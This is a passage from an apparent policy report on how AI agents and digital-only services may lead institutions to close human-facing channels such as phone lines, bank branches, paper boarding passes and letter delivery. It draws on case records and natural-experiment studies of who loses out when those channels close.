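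### Cheap claims and stricter procedures

A third argument for erosion starts with customers' own use of AI. A law professor who blogs as profhoffman sets it out in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, and it has these steps:

1. A well-drafted complaint used to take effort or a lawyer's fee, so a firm could read it as a sign that the customer would persist.
2. AI makes such letters almost free, and firms stop giving them much weight.
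3. Firms look instead for things that are harder to fake, such as full documentation, a formal filing or an appearance in a small claims court.
4. They put more of these demands into their contracts, with strict periods for giving notice.
5. Agents help customers to comply, and courts and regulators begin to assume that everyone has such help.
6. A person without an agent misses a deadline and loses a valid claim.

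Profhoffman expects firms to be strict about procedure and vague about substance. A language model can attack an explicit exclusion, but a phrase like "reasonable wear and tear" depends on facts the customer may not have. He offers this as a guess and considers other outcomes, including contracts that spell everything out. Courts might also refuse to enforce the harshest procedural terms, at least for customers who can afford to litigate.

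An agent can collect ten documents and reply within 48 hours more easily than a person can, so requiring this is a poor way to hold back claims written by agents. A public office that wanted fewer such claims would do better to ask people to come in person. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists in-person appointments among the possible responses, along with fees, identity checks, limits on claims per person and closing digital channels. The paper collects 84 surges in demand that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI. Governments had added obstacles of some kind in 14 of these cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

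Some of those responses would make an institution rely more on its counters. That would suit someone who lives near the office and has a free afternoon, but would be useless to someone housebound. Schmitz and colleagues warn that added obstacles tend to deter poorer, vulnerable and less digitally literate people most. So claims that are easy to file could put pressure on unaided people even where the counter stays open, but the pressure need not favour agents.

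A firm that pays claims with its own money has a different motive from an office that is short of staff. If extra paperwork makes customers without AI agents give up, the firm saves money even though the agents can complete it. The UK government's *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026) cites a 2024 Which? survey, which estimated that about 1.2 million energy customers in Britain were £166 million worse off in total because they had given up trying to resolve a problem. The survey does not show that suppliers wanted this, but it shows how much money can depend on whether customers persist.

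Bodies that judge disputes but don't pay the claims seem to want less paperwork. The Energy Ombudsman, a free service for settling disputes with British suppliers, advises customers that AI does not in itself make a case stronger. Its *Using AI to help with your energy dispute* (2026) asks for a straightforward account in the customer's own words, backed by evidence such as bills or photographs. Energy Ombudsman Tasmania's *Using AI to write your complaint?* goes further, warning that AI-written complaints often cause delays and that the office is not looking for legal arguments. Long AI-written letters take up these offices' time, so they have good reason to want shorter ones. A supplier's complaints department has the same reason, but it may weigh this against the money the supplier saves when people give up.

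### Why human-facing channels might get cheaper

The argument for expecting human channels to survive is that institutions drop them mainly because they are expensive. AI makes them cheaper, so institutions should keep more of them.

Telephone lines are the clearest example. If AI voices cut the fixed cost of the earlier insurer's line from £100,000 to £10,000, and the extra cost per caller from £20 to £2, the closing threshold at a leaving share of 0.3 would fall from 100% of customers to under 4%. An insurer might then keep the line for a small minority. But the saving comes from removing the employees, so callers would also lose the employees' discretion. A cheap automated line may even lead an insurer to close its staffed line sooner, since callers would still have a number to ring and less reason to leave.

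Readable pages could become cheap in a similar way. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) describes a working system in which an agent builds a small application for the task at hand, with tables, filters and buttons, and revises it as the user clicks. People would therefore not have to read raw data if an institution offered only an agent interface. The legal scholars Arbel and Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers* that language models can also make complex contract terms short and easy to understand.

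Whether this software preserves a human-facing channel depends on who runs it. If the supplier uses it to produce an ordinary web page, the customer can use the page without an agent, and the supplier has kept the channel at low cost. If the customer's own agent produces the page, the supplier pays nothing, but she can read her bill only by using an agent, which doesn't help someone who wanted to avoid agents.

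Institutions also have to keep their readable pages for as long as agents rely on them, which may be some time. Windows and web browsers already hold a description of what is on the screen, including the name, role and state of each button, because screen readers for blind people need it. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) passes this description to a language model, which chooses one action at a time and checks the result. Applications don't have to be redesigned for this, though Thota expects future systems to have one layer for people and a parallel one for agents. Customers who use screen readers could benefit too, because a supplier that wants agents to read its pages correctly has to label its buttons properly.

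Thota's system is a prototype, with demonstrations such as writing an essay in Notepad. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues instead for a new type of interface designed for agents, because neither pages for people nor existing programming interfaces suit them well. If developers build it and agents switch to it, the old page loses most of its traffic, and the supplier has to decide whether the remaining users justify its upkeep. Agents that can use ordinary pages may postpone that decision for years, but they don't remove the need to make it.

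The last argument is that some customers will pay for human service, so somebody will sell it. This is plausible for new purchases, as with the specialist insurer that charges more and has staff answer the phone. The argument is weaker for disputes. An overcharged customer has to get the bill corrected by the supplier that issued it, even if she switches to a better one. Someone appealing a public office's decision usually cannot switch to a competitor.

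### Who designs the translation

These replies depend heavily on a layer of software between the person and the institution, and whoever owns that layer decides how it works. In Xie and Xie's design, the agent determines how to structure, group and reveal information, and users need not "even be aware of the underlying agent". This makes the interface pleasant, but the agent could also show a large button for accepting a bill and put the option to dispute it two menus down. The designer might choose this layout because suppliers pay commission, or because most users accept and it saves them a click.

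Competition between agents helps a customer keep deciding for herself. If she doubts one agent's summary, she can ask another company's agent to read the same data, and a disagreement would alert her. Her ability to act without an agent is harder to restore. However good the summaries are, the institution still has to accept something she can do without software of her own, such as making a spoken complaint or sending a signed letter.

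### Disputing an energy bill

Suppose a British electricity supplier bills a customer £640 when she usually pays about £100. The bill uses a meter reading of 48,210, but her meter shows 46,210. At 27p a unit, the extra 2,000 units add £540 to the bill.

Her rights come from *The Gas and Electricity (Consumer Complaints Handling Standards) Regulations 2008* (Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, 2008). A supplier's procedure must allow complaints by telephone or in person, or in writing, at every stage. The supplier must record each complaint and review how it was handled if the customer asks. The possible remedies must include an apology, an explanation, corrective action and, where appropriate, compensation. If the supplier can't resolve the complaint, or runs out of time, it must tell her in writing that she can go to the ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman's decision binds the supplier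 but not her. She may have to wait eight weeks before going to the ombudsman, though the UK government plans to reduce this to six.

**With a staffed line**, she can see both the bill and the meter, and she calls and reads out the number. The employee may notice that 48,210 doesn't fit her past use and correct it. If the employee insists the reading is right, she can argue, offer a photograph or ask for a review. If the supplier offers £200 off, she can take it or hold out for the full £540. If they reach deadlock, she can take the case to the ombudsman herself.

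She can do every step unaided, though she may not know about the last one, going to the ombudsman. Suppliers correctly told customers about the ombudsman in only 48% of cases on average in 2025, according to the Energy Ombudsman (2026). How much the staffed line helps her also depends on the employee's authority to change a bill.

**With an AI voice line**, she sees the same bill and the same meter. She may be better off if the meter was simply misread, because the software can answer at once and correct the bill from a photograph. She has more trouble if it can't override the stored reading, because she can choose only among the outcomes it offers and may never learn that an employee could have offered another. The software may also log her call as a query rather than a complaint. The regulations define a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction that gets or expects a response, so her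 call would count as one, but she would have to know that and get the supplier to correct its record.

To contest the software's answer, she needs somebody who can overrule it. The 2008 regulations require a route for spoken complaints but don't say that a person must answer the telephone. *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, by the energy regulator Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman, fills some of this gap. Ofgem expects companies to make it easy to speak to a human and to offer alternatives to people who cannot or do not want to use digital tools. She has lost little if her supplier does this. Otherwise, she can still complain by herself and go to the ombudsman, but she may wait weeks before a person first judges a mistake that anyone could see from a photograph.

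**With only an agent interface**, the supplier sends the billing data to her agent. This arrangement is hypothetical, and the 2008 regulations would not allow it for complaints. She may see more than before, because the agent could chart her use and point out the jump before she opens the bill. On a half-hourly tariff, the agent may be the only practical way to find an error. Part of what this requires is already planned in Britain, where a scheme due to begin in March 2027 will let customers share half-hourly meter data with authorised companies. But she sees the data as her agent arranges it, and the only thing she can check for herself is the number on the meter in her hall.

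She then tells the agent to dispute the reading. The interface has fields for the account, the correct reading, a photograph and a reason code. These work well for a misread meter, but there may be no code for an electrician mixing up her meter with her neighbour's. An employee could have listened to her explanation, but the agent would have to choose the nearest code or give up.

She can still decide whether to accept £200, as long as the agent brings her the offer instead of settling under a standing instruction. The agent can also send the case to the ombudsman on the first permitted day, which would help the many customers whose suppliers never mention the ombudsman. The agent's own mistakes are harder for her to contest. If it mistakenly entered 48,210 in the field for the correct reading, she needs a record of what it sent, and she can't ring the supplier to correct it. A second agent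 might find the error and resubmit the claim.

Without an agent, she can see that the bill is wrong but has no way to tell the supplier. The ombudsman would accept an account in her own words, but only after the supplier had failed to resolve her complaint or run out of time to do so. The supplier's time limit would never start, because she could not make the complaint.

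## Closures on record: bank branches, app-only services and letters

The supplier that takes complaints only from agents is hypothetical, but banks, airlines and postal companies have already closed channels that some customers still used. Counts and company statements show when these channels closed and roughly how many people still used them at the end. They are less useful for explaining why a channel closed, because the explanation usually comes from the company that closed it.

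### British bank branches

According to Which? (2026), British banks and building societies have closed 6,872 branches since January 2015, or 69% of the network. *Bank branch closures* (Wilson, 2017), which Which? has kept up to date, lists the yearly figures. Closures peaked at 867 in 2017 and fell to 369 in 2020, when several banks shelved their plans because of the pandemic. They rose to 735 in 2021 and were down to 433 by 2025.

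Banks closed fewer branches in 2025 than in 2017, but the share of remaining branches they closed was similar, at about 10% in 2017 and about 11% in 2025. If the 6,872 closures are 69% of the network, the banks started with about 10,000 branches. Ignoring new openings, they had roughly 8,700 left at the start of 2017 and 3,800 at the start of 2025.

Later closures have also reduced access more than earlier ones, because they are more likely to remove the last branch in an area. When 6,161 branches had closed, or 62% of the network, 30 parliamentary constituencies had no bank branch, according to Which?'s *Yorkshire has the worst bank branch access in the country*. After another 7% of the original network closed, that number rose to 55. Those constituencies are home to nearly six million people, and another 100 constituencies now have only one branch.

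The Office for National Statistics also includes credit unions and counts the branches that are open. Its total fell 34%, from 10,410 in 2019 to 6,870 in 2024, according to City AM's *UK banks carry out sweeping branch closures as customers go digital* (2025). The 2024 figure resembles the Which? total for closures only by coincidence. City AM also reports estimates by the consultancy Kearney that Spain lost 37% of its branches over five years and the Netherlands 48%. These totals don't show whether Dutch customers moved online sooner or Dutch banks were quicker to cut branches that people still used.

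### Did customers leave the branches first?

Banks say they are closing branches because their customers' habits have changed. Santander attributes its latest closures to customers now completing 96% of their transactions digitally (Witherden and Wilson, *Santander to close 40 branches in 2026*). Lloyds cites falling branch visits (Wilson, *Lloyds Banking Group to close 158 branches in 2026*).

Santander's figure is a share of transactions, which can differ greatly from the share of customers. If every customer made 24 digital transactions a year and one in a branch, 96% of transactions would be digital, yet every customer would still use a branch. City AM reported that 59% of British customers used digital methods in 2024, up from 33% in 2020. Branch visits also tend to matter more than the average payment. Wilson says banks usually ask customers to come in for anti-fraud checks and to discuss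 documents such as a power of attorney.

AI agents would make the share of transactions an even more misleading measure of how many customers still use branches and phone lines. An agent might check a balance fifty times a day, so a bank could truthfully report that software made 99% of contacts even if most of its customers still phoned or visited once or twice a year.

Falling visits probably both caused branch closures and resulted from them. Santander had 444 branches in March 2025 and will have 305 after the latest round of closures. Its branch transactions would fall even if customers of the remaining branches visited as often as before. In a Which? survey of its members, 40% had lost their local branch within five years. Many of them presumably switched to online banking because of it, and they would then appear in their bank's figures as customers who had gone digital.

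The pandemic is a partial test of whether fewer visits lead banks to close branches, because it kept people out of branches for a reason unrelated to closures. Closures roughly doubled in 2021, to 735. Banks had postponed some of these from 2020, but the average for the two years was still 552, compared with 444 in 2019. This is modest evidence that visits affect closures. A better test would compare visits to individual branches before banks decided which ones to close.

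A bank doesn't have to close its branches even if visits fall. Nationwide, a member-owned building society, promised in 2019 to keep its branches open and has extended the promise to 2030. It now has the largest branch network of any single brand. Like the specialist insurer in the earlier cost model, it may gain customers as its rivals withdraw.

NatWest has also promised not to close any more branches until at least 2029 and to spend £50 million on its network, after closing more than a thousand (Norman, 2026, *Natwest to pump £50m into branches after shuttering a thousand*). It made the promise in June 2026, a month after the government announced a review of face-to-face banking, so political pressure may have contributed. The Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services* later concluded that existing provision did not meet the needs of people who require in-person services. In November,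 the government promised to protect access by law (HM Treasury, 2026, *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking*).

### Ryanair's app-only boarding passes

Ryanair switched to app-only boarding passes on a single day, 12 November 2025, which makes cause and effect easier to see. Until then, passengers who checked in online could show the pass on a phone or print it at home. Two months before the change, the airline estimated that about 20% of passengers relied on printed passes, according to Which?'s *Ryanair bans paper boarding passes from November* (2025). On the day of the change, it said that 90% of its more than 206 million passengers already used the app, as RTÉ's *Ryanair moves to 100% digital boarding passes* reports. The remaining passengers therefore made somewhere between 20 and 40 million journeys a year.

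On the first day of Ryanair's switch to digital boarding passes, more than 98% of over 100,000 passengers used one, according to the airline's *Day one of digital boarding passes* (2025). That jump was too sudden to be a gradual change of habit. Chief executive Michael O'Leary had predicted that if the app was the only way to fly with Ryanair, passengers would "convert, and they do", quoted in Traveltalk's *Ryanair to phase out paper boarding passes*.

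However, the 98% covers only people who turned up to fly, so it leaves out anyone who chose another airline or stayed at home. Which? cites an Ofcom finding that 17% of people aged 65 and over don't own a smartphone. It also points out that some regional airports offer few alternatives to Ryanair, which would keep the share of passengers who leave low.

A Ryanair passenger without a smartphone can check in on the website from a computer and collect a free paper pass at the airport. Ryanair will also help if her phone breaks after she has checked in. But if she has not checked in online, she has to pay a fee at the airport (£55 before the change, according to Which?). Someone who uses neither a phone nor a computer therefore has to pay or find somebody to check in for her. An insurer could set a similar condition by having staff help only customers whose AI agent has already opened a case.

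Ryanair still had to use paper boarding passes at some airports. When the rule changed, airports in Morocco, most airports in Turkey, and Tirana airport in Albania didn't accept phone passes for flights to the UK, so passengers on those flights needed a printed pass.

Ryanair expected to save up to €40 million a year by ending paper boarding passes, or about 19 cents per passenger. That is between €1 and €2 for each passenger who used paper, so a small charge for a paper pass could have recovered the same amount. But a charge would not have moved all of them into the app, and Ryanair seems to want them there. Ryanair's *Digital Boarding Pass* lists flight information and easier rebooking among the reasons for the change, and an airline can also sell extras through an app.

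An institution would have less reason to push customers towards other companies' AI agents than towards its own app. An airline gains a direct connection with a customer who installs its app, but may lose that connection if an outside agent makes all her bookings. Amazon has blocked outside agents, which suggests that some firms would rather keep customers on their own pages. These firms could keep their apps and websites for longer than they would if they considered only running costs.

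### Two reversals

Ryanair will have to accept printed boarding passes again in the European Union. Portugal's aviation regulator had already told the airline that it could not turn away checked-in passengers, whether their pass was digital or printed, according to Travel Tomorrow. In July 2026 the European Parliament voted by 646 to 12 to let passengers choose freely between a digital and a physical pass. The Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) says the rules also bar airlines from making people use an app or open an account to get a pass. *Air passenger rights reform* (Heinz, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU approved the rules six days after the vote and that they apply from mid-2027.

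Legislators could act within eight months of Ryanair's change because they were already revising the law. The European Commission had proposed new passenger rights in 2013, and negotiations were still under way when Ryanair stopped accepting paper boarding passes. Most people who lose a channel will lose it when no suitable bill is under discussion.

The new right also has a gap. The joint text from the Council of the EU (2026) covers passengers who print a digitally issued boarding pass or ask the airline for a printed copy "after check-in". If an airline accepts check-in only online, a passenger may need the internet to qualify, and the airline could apparently still charge someone who can't check in that way.

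Objections stopped a plan to close most of the ticket offices at English stations. Train companies proposed the closures in July 2023, saying that passengers bought only about 12% of tickets at ticket offices. Railway rules required the companies to consult the public first and gave two passenger watchdogs, Transport Focus and London TravelWatch, the power to object. The public sent in about 750,000 responses, and both watchdogs objected. On 31 October the government asked the companies to withdraw the plan.

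The consultation took place while the offices were still staffed and open to passengers. Passengers who print their boarding passes will have waited about 20 months to get the option back. Many may have grown used to the app in that time, and a channel that reopens after such a gap may attract too few users to last without the law that restored it.

### Letters in Denmark

Demand for letters in Denmark fell partly because public authorities there write to people through Digital Post, a secure online mailbox. Copenhagen Economics' *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026) describes this fall as intended. (The USO is the universal service obligation, the duty to deliver post everywhere.) It reports that about 95% of residents over 15 are registered for Digital Post and the other 5% have a formal exemption. Digital Post is an example of digital by default, a policy of offering a service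 online first and treating every other route as an exception.

PostNord, which belongs to the Danish and Swedish states, handled 1.45 billion letters in Denmark in 2000 and 110 million in 2024, according to My Modern Met's *Denmark’s Historic Postal Service Ends Letter Delivery After 400 Years*. In 2023 Denmark paid it an estimated 150 million kroner to cover the cost of universal service. Since a new Postal Act took effect on 1 January 2024, no single company has had to deliver letters everywhere. PostNord then dropped its 12-kroner letter, which raised its lowest price to 25 kroner.

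Letter volumes then fell much faster. The Universal Postal Union's *Denmark’s postal reform* reports 196 million letters in 2020, 147 million in 2023 and around 90 million in 2025, a decline of about 9% a year before the reform and about 22% a year after it. My Modern Met attributes the drop in 2024 to higher postage. The timing suggests that the price increase drove some senders away, though others would have gone online anyway. PostNord could then cite falling volumes as its reason for leaving the market, although its own price increase had probably contributed to the fall.

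PostNord began removing its last 1,500 mailboxes on 1 June 2025 and delivered its final letter on 30 December (PostNord, 2025).

Danes can still send letters through DAO, a private company that also delivers newspapers, magazines and parcels. Because all of these share the cost of a delivery round, DAO can keep operating with fewer letters than a company that delivers only letters. In the earlier cost model, this would mean a lower fixed cost and so a lower closing threshold. DAO expects to carry about 80 million letters in 2026, according to Malay Mail (2025).

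An official at the Danish transport ministry told the Universal Postal Union that Denmark had not abolished the universal service but had left it to the market. The market has done well on speed. In May 2025 DAO delivered 88% of letters within two days, compared with 24% for letters that people handed in at PostNord's counters. But sending a letter takes more effort, especially for housebound people. DAO's mailboxes are inside shops, and people who can't get to one have to pay extra for collection, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Denmark’s postal service is about to stop delivering physical letters*.

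The arrangement also depends on one company, DAO. The government planned tenders for three services that companies might neglect, but only the one for blind and partially sighted people went ahead as intended. After PostNord announced its departure, the government replaced the tender for small islands with a fund, probably because DAO would have been the only bidder. The minister can still appoint an operator if the market fails and has not yet needed to. But if DAO left too, a replacement might have to rebuild much of the network.

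### What went first, and who was left

In Denmark, PostNord withdrew its cheapest letter first, then about 1,000 mailboxes, then the remaining 1,500, and finally letter delivery itself. It still delivers letters in Sweden, where the government has proposed allowing it an extra day to do so, according to PostNord's *Income affected by closure of mail business in Denmark* (2026). PostNord favors such changes as a way to keep the Swedish service going without state support. A slower or more limited service may therefore be an early stage of closure or a way to avoid it.

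Banks have cut services and opening hours as well as branches. Of the 305 branches Santander plans to keep, 36 have reduced hours and 19 have no counter. In some places that have lost a branch, a member of staff visits a library or community centre on set days. The national counts don't record whether a branch had shortened its hours before it closed. If it had, some customers would have stopped coming because of the new hours, and the bank could have treated the drop in visits as a reason to close.

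Ryanair withdrew home-printed boarding passes first and kept the staffed airport desk as a fallback, though O'Leary said in 2025 that he expected to get rid of almost all of these desks. An institution does not always cut its most expensive channel first, particularly if it wants to steer people towards a new one.

The size of the remaining group depends on what each institution counted:

| Channel | Remaining use around the decision | What people could use instead |
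|---|---|---|
| Santander branches, 2026 | up to 4% of transactions | post offices, visiting staff on set days, or the app |
| Ryanair's printed passes, 2025 | 10–20% of passengers | a free pass at the airport after online check-in |
| PostNord's Danish letters, 2025 | 5% of residents exempt from Digital Post | letters through DAO |
| English ticket offices, 2023 plan | about 12% of tickets | not needed, because the offices stayed open |

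These percentages can't be ranked because they measure shares of different things, namely transactions, passengers, residents and tickets. They also don't show that a channel closes once its share falls to between 4% and 20%, because closures make news and channels that survive with a small share of users, such as cash in Swedish shops, do not. But none of these institutions waited until almost nobody used the channel, and Ryanair withdrew an option that passengers still relied on for tens of millions of journeys a year.

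The share of customers who left was probably low in these cases, because bank customers could open an app and people with letters to post could take them to a different shop. An insurer that replaced its readable website with an agent interface might lose a larger share, because it would be asking customers to use an agent instead of dealing with it themselves.

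## Natural experiments on the people who kept to the old channel

Records of closures show when people lost a branch or an office, but not what happened to them next. Some would have stopped going anyway, and others may have found a substitute that suited them. To isolate the effect of a change, economists compare places where it happened early with similar places where it happened later or not at all. Suppose applications for a benefit fall by 12% in towns that lose an office and by 2% in towns that keep theirs. The closures then account for about ten percentage points of the fall, provided applications would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups of towns.

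Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They have used it to study bank customers and benefit claimants in the United States and shoppers in Mexico.

### Higher prices at the branches that stayed open

3G mobile networks made it practical to bank on a phone, and they reached some US counties years before others. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Bank competition amid digital disruption*, used this difference in timing to study how banks responded. Where 3G arrived, households comfortable with technology took up mobile banking, and banks closed branches, especially in counties with younger populations.

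Banks that relied less on branches closed some of them and competed on price, while banks that relied more on branches kept them and raised their spreads. A saver's spread is the gap between the market interest rate and the rate the bank pays her, so a wider spread means she earns less.

In the paper's first draft (2022), the three economists trace the price rises to a change in who still used branches. Before mobile banking, every bank served a mixture of customers. Once people who liked banking by phone could move to online rivals, the banks with branches served mainly people who needed a branch. These customers now had fewer branches to choose from, so a bank could raise its prices without losing many of them.

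The earlier cost model left this out. If the specialist insurer in that model behaved like the branch banks, it would charge prices above the level needed to match its rivals' profits, because its customers would have no other insurer they could telephone.

New competitors may not solve the problem. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan found in *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025) that American banks kept branches where savers were less sensitive to interest rates, because they could earn wider spreads there. New entrants avoided those places, since customers who rarely switch are hard to win.

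Drafts of the 3G paper give a rough idea of the size of these effects, though their estimates differ. For a later draft, Jiang and colleagues matched maps of 3G coverage from 2007 to 2018 with records of bank branches, the interest rates branches offered and a government survey of about 33,000 households. They compared counties in the same state where coverage grew at different speeds. Full coverage reduced the number of branches in a county by 1.4%. More than twice as many branches closed in counties with a large share of people under 55 as in counties with a small share. The quarter of banks that relied least on branches cut theirs by 4%.

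The number of branches nationwide fell by 9% over the period, and Jiang and colleagues attributed only about a sixth of that to 3G. The price changes were small too. Banks that relied little on branches narrowed their spread on savings by 1.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while banks that relied heavily on them widened theirs by 1.6, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Mobile Banking, a Boon to Many, Disadvantages Those Who Bank at Branches*. On savings of $10,000, the increase costs a saver $1.60 a year.

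The later draft estimated a far larger loss to older savers, at 7 cents for every dollar on deposit, or $700 on $10,000 of savings. Its model infers how much customers value branches and puts a dollar value on the ones they lost, so most of the estimate reflects inconvenience rather than lost interest. In the first draft, people who relied on branches lost from the closures and price rises but began to come out ahead once new banks entered the market. Older savers do lose in the published paper, but the size of the loss depends heavily on how the model values a branch.

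The household survey gives more direct evidence of harm. In the later draft, after 3G arrived, people over 45 became 12.6% more likely to have no bank account or to depend partly on financial services outside banks, while people under 45 became 24.9% less likely to be in either position. The average customer may still have gained. Koont (2023) found that digital banking lowered banks' average markups and that consumers received most of the benefit, though their gains went mainly to wealthier people.

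The main weakness of the comparison is that mobile companies tended to build first in affluent areas. To address this, Jiang and colleagues used differences in how often lightning strikes each county. Frequent strikes make a network expensive to maintain, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy counties for reasons unrelated to banking. Their results held when they used only the differences in coverage that they could predict from lightning frequency. This method still assumes that lightning affects banks only through mobile networks, which seems reasonable but is hard to prove.

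An older person's access to a branch therefore depended partly on her neighbours. If she lived among younger people, her branch was more likely to close, however often she used it. Her access also depended on customers for other products. In the later draft's model, mobile technology would not have made older savers worse off if it had improved only savings accounts. It hurt them because it also drew younger borrowers away from branches, and a branch needs both borrowers and savers to cover its costs. Similarly, an insurer with one telephone line for home and car insurance could find the line no longer worth running if all its car customers switched to AI agents.

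### Crowding at the offices that stayed open

When an office closes, the people who used it can often go to the next nearest one, which can then become more crowded. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied how such closings affected applications for disability benefits in the United States. The Social Security Administration runs these benefits, and staff at its local offices help people apply. They take applicants through detailed forms about treatment, work history and daily activities, and often collect the medical records, but they don't make the medical decision.

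The agency closed 118 of these offices from 2000 onwards, and closures peaked after the 2011 spending cuts. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. Their data covered every application that reached a medical examiner between 1990 and 2015.

Applications fell by 10% in the areas that lost an office, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%. The fall took about six months to develop and was still there two years after the closure. In an average postal area, the closures led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones every three months. These figures imply that nearly four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of all applications, so the closures mostly discouraged people who qualified.

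Some of the fall in awards may instead have come from people who applied without much help, sent in less medical evidence, and were refused for that reason. The totals don't distinguish them from people who never applied, but both groups lost benefits they might have received if the office had stayed open.

Applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions but by only 3.3% among the most severely disabled, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. They also fell more among younger applicants (13%) than among people over 50 (5%), so the people who depend on an office are not mainly old.

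#### Why crowding mattered more than travel

After a closure, driving to the nearest open office took ten minutes longer on average, and public transport took 37 minutes longer. The remaining offices also became busier. Visitors waited 4.8 minutes longer to see someone, an increase of 36%, and applications took 3.4 days longer to process. The number of applications that took more than 40 days rose by 70%.

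Deshpande and Li estimated that crowding caused 54% of the fall in applications, the longer drive 4%, and other difficulties of switching offices 42%. One reason they give for crowding mattering more than distance is that more people phone a local office than visit it. Distance makes no difference to callers, but an overstretched office is slow to serve both callers and visitors.

Few people would give up a disability benefit because of five more minutes in a waiting room. The longer wait is probably a sign of wider strain, since staff with more cases have less time to return a call or chase a missing record. Deshpande and Li used waiting and processing times as stand-ins for crowding because both were measurable, but neither shows how much help an applicant received.

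Applications also fell in areas around the neighbouring offices. People there had no further to travel, but they now shared their office with people whose own had closed. A closure can therefore harm people who still have the channel they always used.

The agency was more likely to close an office that served fewer people, received fewer applications or had other offices nearby. Deshpande and Li found nothing that consistently predicted which year an office would close, so they compared earlier closures with later ones. However, the results apply to the sort of office the agency was willing to close. Travel might matter much more if it closed an office with no other within a hundred miles.

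Most of the savings from closing an office came from rent, because the agency generally offered the staff jobs at other offices in the region. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures' costs to society were 5.4 times their benefits, with a net loss of $1.2 billion for all 118 closures. That result relies on the government's own standard for who deserves disability payments. If only the most severely disabled deserve them, the closures are a net gain.

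### Indiana's claimants without caseworkers

Indiana went further and stopped assigning each family a local caseworker who knew its situation. In December 2006 it signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to process applications and renewals for food aid, cash aid for families and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Under the new system people applied online or by telephone, and about 1,500 of the state's 2,200 welfare employees moved to IBM's call centres.

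People therefore still staffed the telephone line, but callers spoke to a different operator each time, and no operator was responsible for seeing a case through. The system also treated mistakes more harshly. A missing document could count as a refusal to cooperate, and the letter that followed did not specify what was wrong. About 11,000 documents were unprocessed by the end of 2007, and nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009. When Indiana later sued IBM, it cited a woman who had lost her Medicaid because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, even though she had telephoned the call centre to explain.

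The state introduced the system in three waves from October 2007 and stopped after reaching 59 of its 92 counties. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared these counties with the ones that had kept their caseworkers, leaving out the two most populous. They used records of nearly three million recipients, linked to tax data on income. A year after the change, enrolment in the 59 counties had fallen by 15% for food aid, 24% for cash aid and 4% for Medicaid, relative to the other counties.

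#### Who dropped out

Under the automated system, existing recipients in greater need were more likely to drop out. People who left food aid in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than expected from the comparison, and their rate of disability was 5.1% higher. But among new applicants, the better-off were more likely to give up, and those who were approved had incomes 8.9% lower than expected.

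Wu and Meyer explain this with a model in which paperwork deters two kinds of people. Some could manage it but don't think the benefit is worth the trouble, and they are more common among new applicants. Others need the benefit badly but can't manage it, and they are more common among existing recipients. Those the system removed included some of the poorest recipients. The average income of the remaining recipients still fell slightly, so that figure alone could wrongly suggest that the system had directed aid to those who needed it most.

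The decline in enrolment also differed between the three benefits. Recipients of cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change in income. Food aid required renewal every six to twelve months, and Medicaid usually once a year. To check whether paperwork or differences between recipients explained the gap, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had received all three benefits before the change. Over the next three years, enrolment among these people fell by 11.5% for cash aid and 4.2% for food aid, and barely fell for Medicaid. How often people had to deal with the system therefore seems to have mattered more than differences between recipients.

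Losses from frequent renewals add up quickly. If 5% of people fail each renewal for reasons unrelated to whether they qualify, 95% are still enrolled after a year with one renewal, but only 54% after a year with twelve. People who do their own paperwork would face the 54% rate if institutions began to ask for monthly confirmations because AI agents can easily supply them.

#### Why the scheme ended

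Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009 because of the unanswered calls, lost documents and wrongful refusals, and asked IBM for a plan to fix them. In December it ended the contract. It replaced the system with a mixed one that returned decisions to local offices and gave people more chance to meet a caseworker.

Four years after the contract ended, Medicaid enrolment was still about 2% lower in the counties that had been through the change. The gap in cash aid had disappeared, probably because lifetime limits had left few of the original recipients eligible.

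The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others, and a recession began soon after the first wave. Wu and Meyer show that enrolment in the two groups had moved together for years beforehand, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the state changed whole regions at a time, so the study has fewer independent cases than counties. When they allowed for this, the results for food and cash aid became less certain, and the Medicaid result was no longer statistically significant.

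A bigger difficulty for this report is that several things changed at once. Families lost their caseworkers, had to use the telephone or internet, faced stricter rules and dealt with a contractor that lost their documents. The Becker Friedman Institute also attributes the falls to a combination of less personal help, lower tolerance for errors and overwhelmed call centres. A competent system without caseworkers might have done much less damage, but the study can't show how much less.

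### A new channel that left the old one open

In Mexico, a sudden move to a new channel helped people outside the group that moved. Between 2009 and 2012 the government gave debit cards to about a million poor households that received cash benefits. The cards reached different towns at different times, and *Financial Technology Adoption* (Higgins, 2024) compares towns that had them with towns still waiting for them. It uses central bank records of when shops adopted card terminals, and data on bank cards, household spending and shops' sales.

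In the typical town, the share of households with a card rose from 36% to 54% in about a week, according to a 2022 manuscript of the study. Small shops that had not thought a terminal worthwhile now had a reason to get one. Two years later, 18% more corner shops had terminals than in towns still waiting for the cards. Supermarkets didn't change, because nearly all of them took cards already.

The network effect also gave other consumers a reason to get a card, and their adoption rose by 21%, although the government had given them nothing. Richer households, many of which already had cards, moved 13% of their supermarket spending to small shops. The shops' sales and profits rose, and supermarkets lost about as much in sales as the shops gained.

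Higgins tested whether other consumers got cards because they had heard about them from the new holders, and found no significant difference in how far adoption spread between places with more and fewer social connections. The increase in adoption was larger where there were few cash machines, which fits the idea that people got cards because they could now use them in shops.

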